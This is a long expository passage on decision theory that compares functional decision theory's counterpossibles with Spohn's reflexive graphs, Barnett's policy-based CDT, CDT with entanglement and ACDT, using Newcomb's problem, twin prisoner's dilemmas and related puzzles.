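A decision function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function outputs "one box", it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. When she supposes that it outputs "both boxes", she supposes something logically impossible. Conditionals that start from an impossibility are called counterpossibles, and apart from ties, an FDT agent needs one to evaluate every option except the one she will choose.

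On the standard account of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true. Timothy Williamson (not the co-author of *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*) defends this view. In his example, whales by nature could not have been fish, so it is true both that if they were fish they would behave differently and that if they were fish they would behave just as they do. Likewise, it would be true both that if F had been "both boxes" the opaque box would have been empty and that it would have been full, so an agent cannot use such conditionals to rank her options.

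Barnett turns the problem into an argument against FDT, using an agent who has just two options, a and b:

1. Option a leads to a better outcome than b. FDT recommends a, so F = a is a logical truth.
2. To evaluate b, the agent supposes that F = b, which contradicts F = a.
3. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. So it follows from F = b that the outcome is better than the one a leads to.
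4. By the second condition in Barnett's definition, this outcome subjunctively depends on F = b. FDT therefore recommends b after all.

Logicians call the rule in step 3 the principle of explosion. The same steps would also prove that b leads to ruin, so classical logic gives the agent no way to rank b against its other options.

The argument depends on that second condition, which admits every logical consequence of the agent's output. Under the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent follows only the arrows in her graph, and no arrow leads from F = b to a fortune. This blocks the explosion, but only because someone has already drawn the right arrows. They could not have found those arrows by deriving what follows from F = b in classical logic, because every statement follows from it.

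### Imagining a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT', that seems to avoid impossible suppositions. An FDT' agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, rather than what would happen if her own function had a different output. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list of candidates, then does what the best one would have her do. Her actual function, d, carries out this search and is not on the list.

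This causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has predicted the output of d. Suppose the agent imagines replacing d with a function that takes one box. If she changes nothing else, the predictor's model is still a model of d, so the contents of the box stay the same and two-boxing is $1,000 better, just as it is for a CDT agent. To get a matching prediction, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as though d itself took one box. She is then supposing that d has an output it does not have, which is the impossibility she wanted to avoid.

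This rules out FDT' only if the predictor's model is tied to d in particular. Barnett prefers to read "the agent's decision function" as whichever function the agent happens to have. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin would then use whatever function the agent uses. The agent could have had a different function, so the supposition that she does is false but not impossible. If she had, a predictor who examined her would have found that function and predicted accordingly. On this reading, the prediction depends causally on what the agent was like when the predictor studied her, and a causal theorist can represent that dependence in an ordinary causal graph. This reading would not help with a twin who came to run the same function without any shared cause.

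### Is the difficulty only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a theory of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but argue that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents also only need to know how a prediction would differ if their function had a different output, which doesn't require a theory of every counterpossible. People manage this fairly well when they notice that somebody is predicting them.

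The mathematical example doesn't cover everything FDT needs. A mathematician can suppose that the conjecture is false because, for all she knows, it is. The FDT agent in Newcomb's problem may already be nearly certain what her function outputs, but she must still work out what would be true if it output something else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. That theorem has been proved, so we can't make sense of the question by appealing to uncertainty about whether it is true. Barnett mentions research on assigning probabilities to logical statements as one proposed remedy, but an account of uncertainty does not by itself explain how to suppose the opposite of something one knows.

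Barnett grants that philosophers have no agreed analysis of causation either, and that nobody takes this to be fatal to CDT. But he thinks such a peculiar problem suggests that FDT starts from the wrong supposition. Soares and Levinstein say that to succeed, FDT needs a worked-out theory of counterpossibles. They say it also needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, so that an imperfect model of the agent still varies with her. The problem of counterpossibles was still unsolved when Kocurek took it up in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). A forum post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, sets counterpossibles aside and relies on a practical standard for when two algorithms are equivalent.

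Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same problem, since a CDT agent in a deterministic world imagines acts that she cannot take. If nobody can control a function's output, they say, nobody can control a determined act either. The comparison is not exact, because a deterministic agent would have acted differently if the past or the laws had been different, whereas no change to either would make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159. Elga's bets make it hard for a causal theorist to say whether the past or the laws would have changed, but both changes are possible.

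### What Schwarz objects to

Schwarz gives the most detailed criticism of the supposition itself in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which contains the objections he raised when reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He does not see why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in her present situation. That is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist, whether or not they follow FDT. As he reads the paper, the agent is certain that she follows FDT and keeps this fixed in every scenario she imagines, and the paper doesn't explain why she should.

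Schwarz then argues that the agent's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes that F has the wrong value. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that F does not have that value. She is therefore certain of some axioms and also of something they rule out, which the rules of probability forbid. This undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their theory satisfies a theorem of Joyce's, on which anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as though maximizing expected utility. Schwarz replies that the theorem applies only if the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act.

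Another objection is that supposing FDT gives a different answer changes much more than one person's act. Supposing that one person acts differently on one occasion is fairly well understood. But if FDT gave a different answer to a problem, every FDT agent who ever faced that problem would act differently. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same. If they didn't, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

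Schwarz illustrates the first of these points with a case called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man would not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent in his position. This result depends partly on how FDT handles observations, because the man already knows that he exists. But the problem would not arise if he supposed that only his own choice were different, since his father's choice would then stay the same.

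### A causal theory with different counterfactuals

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT, and so does the wiki at LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai published a forerunner of FDT in 2009. The wiki's page on causal decision theory calls FDT "explicitly a causal decision theory". According to the page, an FDT agent makes the same kind of intervention as a CDT agent, but at a different point, and then follows only the causal consequences from there. Yudkowsky and Soares more cautiously call FDT a "cousin" of CDT.

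On this description, FDT shares causal decision theory's view that an agent should choose by intervening rather than by conditioning, and that many correlations with her act are irrelevant to what she should do. The remaining disagreement is about the graph. A causal theorist who agreed to include F, with an arrow to the prediction, and to intervene on it would take one box using her own method of calculation. Not everyone who works on FDT would agree that agents should choose by intervening. The same wiki page reports that Dai suspects the finished theory may rest on an improved version of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential version, which would condition on F = a, but they have no definition of conditional probability that works when F = a is logically false.

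However, FDT is causal only in form. In the ordinary sense, the circuits of a calculator in Paris, rather than the function it computes, cause it to display 7336. In the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that copies of a function give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". The wiki page can call everything downstream of F a causal consequence only by extending "causal" to include logical dependence.

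The stretch matters because the usual ways of finding causal arrows no longer work. To learn whether a switch controls a lamp, someone can flip the switch, or compare times when it was on with times when it was off. But nobody can observe the same function giving a different output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are not sure it can be solved with causal graphs. In Newcomb's problem, we can draw the arrow from F to the prediction because we are told that the predictor models the agent. Outside the thought experiment, an agent would have to work out whether a correlation came from a predictor modelling her or from something like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

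## Can a causal theory get the same result by choosing a policy instead of an act?

An FDT agent needs arrows for logical consequences in her graph, and nobody knows how to find them by experiment. Newcomb's problem may not require such arrows, because the CDT agent's graph already includes her predisposition, a physical cause of both her act and the prediction. If she intervened on her predisposition instead of her act, the prediction would vary with her choice and she would take one box.

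Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, developed this idea after more than two decades as a convinced two-boxer. Barnett arrived at a similar theory independently. Both say that their theories are still causal, so they have to explain how an agent choosing now can intervene on something that was in place before the predictor filled the boxes.

### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn thinks his idea is easier to accept in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The scientist checks her intention with a brain scanner and pays her if she has it, even if she never drinks the toxin. By noon, drinking can only make her ill. She knows this in advance, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely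 intend to drink.

Graphs of decision problems usually have a single node for choosing and acting, but Spohn uses two. An action node stands for the act, and a decision node for the state of mind that produces it, including the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. He calls a graph with decision nodes "reflexive" because in it the agent reflects on the causes of her own acts.

If she makes up her mind only at noon, her decision comes after the scan and affects only whether she drinks, so she should decide not to drink. If she makes up her mind before midnight, her decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. Deciding to drink then brings $10,000 and a few hours of illness, and deciding not to drink brings neither, so she should decide to drink. At noon she drinks without reconsidering. Spohn uses "decided" in a strong sense that excludes even the thought of reopening the question.

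He then applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem, where three graphs compete:

| Graph | Where the prediction comes from | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision graph | nothing the agent controls | both boxes |
| Eells's reflexive graph | an unknown factor that also influences her decision | both boxes |
| Spohn's reflexive graph | her decision itself | one box |

In Eells's graph, the unknown factor influences the act only through the decision, so his tickle defence removes the correlation between act and prediction once the agent knows her own state of mind. Spohn removes the unknown factor and draws an arrow from the decision to the prediction. Deciding to take one box then causes the predictor to expect one box, in the ordinary sense of "causes".

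Spohn supports this with a new version of the smoking lesion problem, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. He concludes that a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. But a causal theorist can agree that it would be better not to have the desire, and still say that someone who already has it may as well smoke. The example helps him only if the agent can choose whether to have the desire.

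Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that the agent was committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. He compares the commitment to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she may have held for years without considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of the problem.

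The comparison makes it plausible that a person can have a settled answer before anyone asks for it. Two-boxers already accept this, since they think a predisposition explains the predictor's success. But they deny that the agent is still choosing her predisposition when she stands in front of the boxes. If deliberation only reveals a commitment she already had, it looks more like finding out what the predictor saw than like determining it.

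### An arrow from act to prediction

Spohn also wants to recover an ordinary decision graph, one that leaves out the agent's own decision. He gets it from the reflexive graph in two steps.

The first step, reduction, deletes a node and adds arrows to replace the connections that ran through it. If A causes C and C causes B, deleting C leaves an arrow from A to B. If C causes both A and B, deleting C leaves an arrow between A and B, normally from the earlier variable to the later one. An arrow in a reduced graph can therefore mean that one variable causes another, or that something missing from the graph causes both.

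The second step, truncation, deletes every arrow that ends at an act the agent is now choosing. It has the same effect as the do operator, because the agent sets the act herself.

The two steps recommend taking both boxes in this form of Newcomb's problem. The prediction comes before the act, so deleting the decision leaves an arrow from prediction to act, which truncation then removes. Spohn therefore changes the rule for reduction. When the deleted node is the agent's present decision, every arrow that the deletion leaves between her act and the decision's other effects starts at the act, even if the act comes after those effects. The arrow now runs from act to prediction, so truncation does not remove it, and the standard rule of maximizing expected utility recommends taking one box.

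He insists that this is not backward causation, which he considers absurd. He calls the arrow a "shadow arrow" because it appears when the smaller graph omits a common cause. This is how he justifies the arrow from act to prediction that critics of CDT sometimes draw, but it does not imply that the act would affect the prediction if an outside force controlled the agent's hand.

Spohn changes the rule because he thinks timing should not matter. If the brain scan took place after the drinking, the unmodified rule would produce an arrow from act to scan, and truncation would leave it in place. The decision causes the scan result in the same way whenever the scan happens, so he thinks both cases should keep the arrow. But a causal theorist can also treat the cases alike by dropping the arrow from both. Intervening on the act in the full reflexive graph does this, since it cuts the act off from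 the decision and leaves the scan result unchanged, whether the scan comes before or after the drinking. Spohn's rule is better only if the agent should suppose a different decision and not just a different act. The shadow arrow can't support that assumption, because drawing the arrow already relies on it.

Spohn requires the agent to be certain which decision situation she is in, a condition he takes from Eells. Given that certainty, her act would tell her nothing about the prediction even in Spohn's graph, because her decision explains both the act and the prediction. Spohn therefore removes the certainty, and whatever follows from it, before she calculates, so that she compares her options as though she did not yet know her own mind. Barnett objects that the decision node in this account has only one value, to which the agent gives probability 1, and that Spohn leaves the description of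 its other values to later work. Without them, it is unclear what the agent is supposed to vary.

### Moving the intervention

Barnett believes that his theory, policy-based causal decision theory, is equivalent to Spohn's, but he describes more directly what the agent varies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each decision problem the agent might face. The graph has a policy node, whose possible values have the form "be the kind of agent who takes act a in this problem". Policies that assign the same act to the present problem count as the same. The policy then determines the act with probability 1.

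Write Π for the policy node, and Π = a for the policy of taking a in the present problem. In the notation used above for the other theories:

Policy-based CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(Π = a)]

Barnett uses one graph of Newcomb's problem for both CDT and his own theory, which differ only in where the agent intervenes. The graph is laid out like the FDT agent's, with Π in place of F, the output of her decision function.

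| Intervention on | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| the act (CDT) | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| the policy (policy-based CDT) | $990,000 | $11,000 |

As before, q is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Only intervening on the policy changes the prediction, which matches the policy with probability 0.99. The agent gets the same figures as an FDT agent, but every arrow in her graph represents ordinary causation.

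Intervening on the policy also gives the right answer in the cases where EDT goes wrong. The agent's policy influences neither the lesion in the smoking lesion problem nor the termites in XOR Blackmail, so she smokes and refuses to pay, as an FDT agent does. Barnett considers conditioning on the policy instead of intervening on it, but rejects this because the correlation between policy and lesion would then count against smoking.

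The theory also does well in the cases that were hardest for ordinary CDT. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller's prediction varies with the buyer's policy, so the buyer expects to lose $0.25 on either box and keeps his money. In Death in Damascus, an agent who compares policies sees that she dies under a policy of staying or of fleeing. A policy of using the unpredictable coin is worth about $500,000, so she pays the dollar for it.

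Barnett prefers this theory to FDT mainly because it needs no counterpossibles, since the policy node stands for something physical that could have been different.

The arrows are also easier to find than FDT's logical ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a researcher could discover them by randomly assigning decision rules to agents who face the problem and recording what happens to each. An agent given a one-boxing rule before she meets the predictor would usually find the box full.

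### Policies made of future acts

Under one natural way of choosing a policy, a CDT agent that evaluates whole policies instead of single acts still does not take one box. This follows from a result that Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) proved in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

They consider an agent that takes an act aₜ at each step t and then receives an observation eₜ. A state s, hidden from the agent, may influence both its acts and its observations. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. A policy here is a rule that gives the next act for every possible history h of past acts and observations.

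A causal agent could evaluate a policy in two ways. It could intervene on its next act only, and deal with each later act when the time comes. Or it could intervene on the whole policy at once, setting every act from now until the last step m to whatever the policy prescribes. Everitt and colleagues' Proposition 7 shows that both methods give the same probability to the next observation. The proof has three steps:

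1. When the agent intervenes on the whole policy, the probability of eₜ is a sum over all hidden states and all possible later observations. Each term multiplies P(s | h), the probability of eₜ given s, h and aₜ, and the probabilities of the later observations eₜ₊₁ to eₘ.
2. For any given hidden state, the probabilities of all the ways the later observations could turn out add up to 1, so they drop out.
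3. What remains is the sum over s of P(s | h) × P(eₜ | s, h, aₜ). This is the formula for intervening on aₜ alone.

The factor P(s | h) is the agent's credence in the hidden state given what has happened so far, and it does not depend on which policy the agent chooses. An agent that resolves to take one box now and on every later occasion still thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.5, and still thinks that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

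The result is specific to causal theories. Everitt and colleagues find that an evidential agent can behave differently depending on whether it conditions on its next act or on its whole policy. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions only on its next act sees the doctor. An agent that conditions on its whole policy, which includes not petting any kitten, takes that policy as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't pay the doctor.

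Barnett's agent escapes Proposition 7 because its policy node stands for something that existed before the prediction and helped to cause it, not for a bundle of future acts. If the node came after the prediction, it would not affect the contents of the box, and the agent would take both boxes. One-boxing therefore depends on the node's position, and choosing a policy instead of an act would not be enough by itself.

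The difference in position can be worth a lot of money. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent, before choosing, can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Their causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, because the fine makes one-boxing the better choice and the predictor will foresee it, but it does not sign after the prediction. An agent who intervenes on an early policy node never needs the contract, because she already counts the million as depending on her policy.

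### What is the policy node?

Each node in a causal graph must stand for something definite. Barnett proposes that the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on a napkin, provided it led causally to the system now running. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

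Barnett includes the word "implements" to deal with determinism. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the world already settles the agent's policy. If anything that settled her policy could be the policy node, she would have to treat the initial state, and everything that followed from it, as hers to choose. He answers that the initial state does not implement her decision procedure on any satisfactory account of how a physical system carries out a computation. Nor does the agent control the person who wrote her source code, although that person influenced it.

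The choice of node settles a dispute with Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein over a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has copied an AI agent's source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays him $100 to deactivate it. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he copies the code but before he decides, the agent can modify itself so that it never pays. Soares and Fallenstein claim that a causal agent would decline to modify itself even if it chose policies, because nothing it does now can affect the researcher's copy. If it holds the probability of blackmail fixed at p, it expects to lose $150 × p if it modifies itself and $100 × p if it doesn't.

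Barnett agrees about ordinary CDT. But his agent intervenes on the original source code, from which the researcher's copy was made. If that code leads the agent to modify itself, the researcher can see that it will refuse to pay, so he does not deploy the virus. Barnett attributes the disagreement to when the policy node exists, since Soares and Fallenstein place the agent's choice after the copying and Barnett places it before.

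His definition is harder to apply to people, for instance when the predictor relies on a gene that determines the agent's choice. The gene existed before any of her neurons, and it probably doesn't implement a decision procedure any more than the initial state of the universe does. If it doesn't, a prediction made from the gene is not an effect of her policy, and she should take both boxes. If it does, the lesion in the smoking lesion problem might also count as part of her policy, in which case she should give up smoking. Barnett finds it intuitive that a lesion only influences a policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general looks "worryingly arbitrary".

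The definition also does not help the agent with Elga's bets on deterministic laws. The state of the world in 1900 came before anything that implements her decision procedure, so she holds it fixed and keeps her hand down in the second bet, as an ordinary CDT agent does.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma as a test

The two theories differ on the twin prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues examine it with mechanised causal graphs. In these graphs, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of an agent's decision is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, so intervening on the rule changes both what she does and what the predictor expects.

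In their version of the twin case, the agent and her opponent are programs with identical source code. Each program's policy is the result of compiling that code, which means translating it into a form that a machine can run. "Changing the agent's policy" could then mean either of two things:

- Replacing the compiled result in the agent's own machine. The twin's policy stays the same, because the shared source code lies upstream of both policies and the intervention does not reach it. Whatever the twin does, defecting is worth $1,000 more.
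- Changing what the source code compiles into wherever anybody compiles it. The twin's policy changes too. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that choosing a policy does not by itself lead to cooperation. They say that only the physical reading, on which the twin is unaffected, uses causation in the usual sense. FDT recommends cooperation because it treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of the agent's own.

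| Theory | What the agent intervenes on | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | her act | both boxes | defect |
| Policy-based CDT, as MacDermott and colleagues model it | her decision rule, with physical arrows | one box | defect |
| FDT | her decision rule, with physical and logical arrows | one box | cooperate |

An agent can also cooperate without choosing a policy. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a theory, new as far as they know, in which she chooses an act and a logical arrow runs from the act to her decision rule. She then takes one box and cooperates. They note a similarity to Spohn's account, in which a shadow arrow also runs from the act to something earlier. Spohn's arrow, however, stands for a physical common cause. Spohn extended his account in an earlier paper on equilibria in games to make cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rational.

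Barnett denies that a causal theory has to recommend defecting. He thinks the story of the twins leaves out an important detail, which is how they came to have the same decision procedure. He describes two ways this could have happened. In both, a professor writes something on a whiteboard, and two infallible students each build an agent.

In one scenario, the professor writes out a complete decision algorithm on the whiteboard and both students implement it. The policy node stands for the earliest faithful implementation, which here is the writing on the whiteboard. Both agents' acts are downstream of that writing, so the agent should cooperate.

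In the other scenario, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The students work separately and happen to build the same algorithm. The policy node stands for one student's design, because the professor's instruction doesn't specify an algorithm. That design has no effect on the other student's, so the agent should defect, even though the two agents are as alike as in the first scenario.

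When both agents get their algorithm from the same source, Barnett can agree with MacDermott and colleagues on every physical fact. They differ about where the agent's choice enters the graph. MacDermott and colleagues place it after the shared source code has produced two separate policies, and in their physical graph the source is a common cause that the agent does not choose. Barnett places the choice at the source. An experiment would not decide between them. If a researcher gave one agent new rules after the copying, its twin would behave as before, but if the researcher changed the source before the copying, both twins would change.

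Barnett's placement of the policy node is more consistent for a theory that recommends taking one box. Lewis argued that a predictor could work by watching a replica of the agent, and Barnett accepts that any theory should therefore treat predictors and twins alike. If the predictor compiles and runs her own copy of the agent's source code, that copy is related to the agent exactly as the twin is. If the policy node comes after the copying, the agent's choice of policy can't affect her prediction either, and the agent should take both boxes. One-boxing combined with defecting makes sense only if the predictor examines the agent's decision rule itself, while the twin merely shares that rule's source.

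FDT recommends that the students who independently hit on the same algorithm cooperate, since they compute the same function. A causal theory whose arrows represent only physical influence cannot reach this result, even by choosing a policy, because nothing that fixes one student's policy affects the other's. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a program that plays against its own source code. The opponent defects if and only if the program does, but their causal graphs leave out this link because it is logical.

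Barnett presents the two verdicts as a result of being precise about the physical story. An FDT theorist would see them as a fault, because the agent may know everything about how her twin reasons and still not know what to do until she learns about the whiteboard. In practice, with stakes like these, even a small chance of a shared source is enough to favor cooperating. If the agent gives it probability r and averages over the two graphs, cooperating is better by r × $999,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000, which is positive whenever r is above one in a thousand. But an agent who knew that the designs were independent would defect, and would expect her twin to do the same.

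### Does an agent control her policy?

Spohn's and Barnett's proposals both require that the agent can choose something that was in place before the prediction. According to Barnett, James Joyce denies that she can. Like other causal theorists, Joyce accepts that it can be rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. But once it has been made, he says, the agent can only wish she had a one-boxer's options.

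Barnett concedes much of this. He rejects the popular argument that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers end up richer. In his view, a decision theory has to evaluate options from the agent's own perspective, and the agent believes that she can't affect a prediction already made. His case for one-boxing rests instead on his intuition that the prediction tracks whatever she chooses and on the claim that her choice extends to her policy.

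He defends the claim by arguing that a policy is a collection of pairs, each consisting of a decision problem and an act. An agent who is free to choose her act in each problem is therefore free to choose the policy. The arguments people give for one-boxing or two-boxing are also general, so they commit those people to acts in other problems. One objection is that he has replaced the question of what to do with the question of what kind of person to be. He answers that his theory still ranks acts and only changes how the agent works out what each act is worth.

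Causal theorists describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem as rewarding irrationality. The theory instead implies that following a policy becomes rational if a predictor offers a large enough reward for having it. Barnett tests this implication on a story of Derek Parfit's, in which an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit thinks it is rational for the man to make himself irrational. Barnett replies that the man's behavior under the drug is also rational, because it is part of the best available policy. The man still needs the drug because the robber cannot predict what he will do and has to see some sign of it.

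Barnett admits that a supporter of CDT could accept that agents choose their policies and still deny that a policy's effects matter to the decision. The argument also has a gap between two senses of "policy". A policy as a collection of pairs is abstract, and the agent adds to it by acting. The policy node stands for something physical, such as source code or neurons, that existed before the prediction. Being free to choose an act does not obviously give the agent control over the earlier state that led to it. If it did, the same reasoning would give an agent in a deterministic universe control over the initial state of the world. Barnett excludes the initial state because it does not implement the agent's decision procedure, but he does not explain why control should extend back exactly as far as implementation does.

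He could explain why the agent controls her code but not the programmer who wrote it by saying that she is her decision procedure. When the original source code led the predictor to expect one box, that would then be her own doing and not something that happened to her beforehand. But this explanation would make it hard to justify stopping at the earliest implementation. The twin who came to have the same algorithm by coincidence also runs that procedure, so if the agent is the procedure, what the twin does is as much her own doing as what the source code did. An FDT agent reasons this way and cooperates with the twin.

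## Can non-causal links be added to a causal graph?

A causal theorist who wants twins to cooperate even when they share an algorithm by coincidence could keep CDT's formula and add non-causal links to the graph. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by Yudkowsky and Soares's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a correspondent who sees FDT in roughly this way. The correspondent thinks people have sound decision theories but make a mistake in how they formalize problems that contain a very accurate predictor.

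Physics may give us a reason to add non-causal links. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are, and physicists disagree about whether one result influences the other. *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* argues that a causal decision theorist should take all lawlike correlations into account, including these, even if they are acausal. It also argues that experiments on entangled particles are not Newcomb problems, so it gives no support to one-boxing. But if the paper is right, a causal theorist can admit some non-causal links, though it is hard to say which. A rule that admitted the link to the smoking lesion as well as the link to Newcomb's predictor would turn CDT into EDT.

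### Grouping agents that compute the same thing

Causal decision theory with entanglement (CDT+E) is named after those entangled particles. Its designers wanted a more rigorous version of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. According to the wiki page *Timeless Decision Theory*, under that theory agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they implement.

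CDT+E treats an agent as a function a(b, d), which takes a set of beliefs b and a decision problem d and returns an act. It has two versions of entanglement:

- Agents a₁ and a₂ are weakly entangled over a decision d if a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every possible set of beliefs b.
- They are strongly entangled if a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every b and every d.

The weak version therefore requires the agents to agree on the problem at hand, whatever they believe, and the strong version requires them to agree on every problem. Both are equivalence relations, like "has the same birthday as", so each divides the computations in a graph into non-overlapping groups. An agent finds the group that contains her own computation, considers each possible output as if the whole group gave it, and uses ordinary CDT to find the best one.

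In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, the copy belongs to her group. She compares the world where both choose one box with the world where both choose two, and takes one box. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates however the twin got the program, because group membership depends only on what the programs do.

Requiring agreement under every set of beliefs excludes many coincidences. Suppose the agent's opponent is a program that cooperates whatever it believes. The agent may be about to cooperate too, but some beliefs would make her defect, so the two are not entangled and she can't count on its act changing with hers.

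To establish entanglement, the agent looks for a proof that the two functions always agree. She checks whether the two programs have the same structure after she renames their variables. She doesn't have to run either program, so she avoids simulating an opponent who is simulating her. CDT+E's designers used a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof, to verify that weak entanglement is an equivalence relation. But the test misses programs that always agree and have different structures, such as two that sort a list by different methods. An agent who can't find a proof treats her opponent as unconnected and defects.

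The choice between weak and strong entanglement matters when the agents differ slightly or face different problems. Two agents who differ only in whether they enjoy chocolate are not strongly entangled, because they would choose different desserts. In a prisoner's dilemma unrelated to chocolate, they therefore defect against each other under the strong version but cooperate under the weak one.

The strong version does better in counterfactual mugging, in its designers' view. In this case, a predictor tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he therefore asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, he would have given her a larger sum if he predicted that she would pay on tails. Under weak entanglement, she groups herself only with the predictor's model of her facing the request, sees no benefit to either of them, and refuses. Under strong entanglement, her group includes the version of her who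 would have received the prize, so she pays.

One of the designers also tried a compromise in which two agents facing different problems are entangled if they agree about both problems. This covers the chocolate case, but entanglement is then no longer an equivalence relation. Agent A could be entangled with B, and B with C, while A and C disagree about a problem that one of them faces. The groups would then overlap, and the instruction "choose for your whole group" would be ambiguous.

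CDT+E also needs someone to supply the graph. Its designers say they have no procedure for placing computations in it, only for sorting those already there. CDT+E also treats entanglement as all or nothing, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time and may be using a rough model that matches the agent on most problems but not all. The designers suggest assigning probabilities to claims of entanglement, but leave this to later research.

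### Learning which arrows are there

An agent could instead find the links by experience. *ACDT*, a forum post whose title stands for "(a)causal decision theory", describes a version of CDT that does this. The agent follows four steps:

1. She cuts the arrows that lead into her decision, as CDT requires.
2. She adds possible arrows from her decision to every other node in the graph.
3. She works out which of the resulting graphs best predicts what happens.
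4. She applies CDT to that graph.

The theory takes no position on what an extra arrow represents, which could be backward causation or a predictor. *ACDT* defends adding such arrows by arguing that cutting them, as CDT does, is just as arbitrary. It also argues that people learned about causation from experience, and would have formed a different idea of it in a world full of accurate predictors.

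An ACDT agent who has faced Newcomb's problem several times, and has tried both options, finds that the graph with an arrow from her decision to the prediction fits her record better, so she takes one box. Spohn draws the same arrow, but bases it on an argument about her decision rather than on her past choices. Against an identical twin, she notices that they always make the same choice, and cooperates. Presumably she would also stop buying boxes in the Adversarial Offer after getting a few empty ones.

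XOR Blackmail is harder for her, because she has to consider an arrow from her decision to the termites as well as one to the letter. *ACDT* expects her to learn eventually that the termite arrow adds no accuracy, and to refuse to pay. This depends on which cases she counts. Suppose that she hears 100 rumors and that half of the houses have termites:

| | If she always pays | If she always refuses |
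|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 50 | 50 |
| Letters received | 50 | 50 |
| Houses with termites among those with a letter | 0 | 50 |

Her policy doesn't affect how many houses have termites. But she only has a decision to make when a letter comes, and if she records only those cases, paying appears to prevent termites every time. To learn the right graph, she must also count the houses she received no letter about.

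What she learns also depends on how she picks the option to try. If she tosses a coin that nobody can predict, the predictor's guesses will not match her choices, and her data will favor the ordinary CDT graph. If she follows her inclinations, her choices will match the predictor's guesses, but they will also match the presence of a lesion that shapes her inclinations. If she is a computer program and chooses by a fixed calculation whose results look random, her choices will match the guesses of a predictor who runs her program, but not the presence of a lesion. This method separates predictors from lesions, as FDT requires, but only for predictors who copy her whole procedure.

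*ACDT* acknowledges other limits of the theory. The agent needs many examples before she accepts an unusual graph. She cannot learn from what happened to other people until she has learned that similar agents are evidence about herself. She refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging unless the extra arrows start from her policy instead of her act. She may never engage in acausal trade, meaning cooperation with agents she can neither observe nor communicate with, because no experience could show her that the link exists. The post compares this to a Newcomb problem in which the money goes to a charity that may not exist, and the agent never finds out whether it does.

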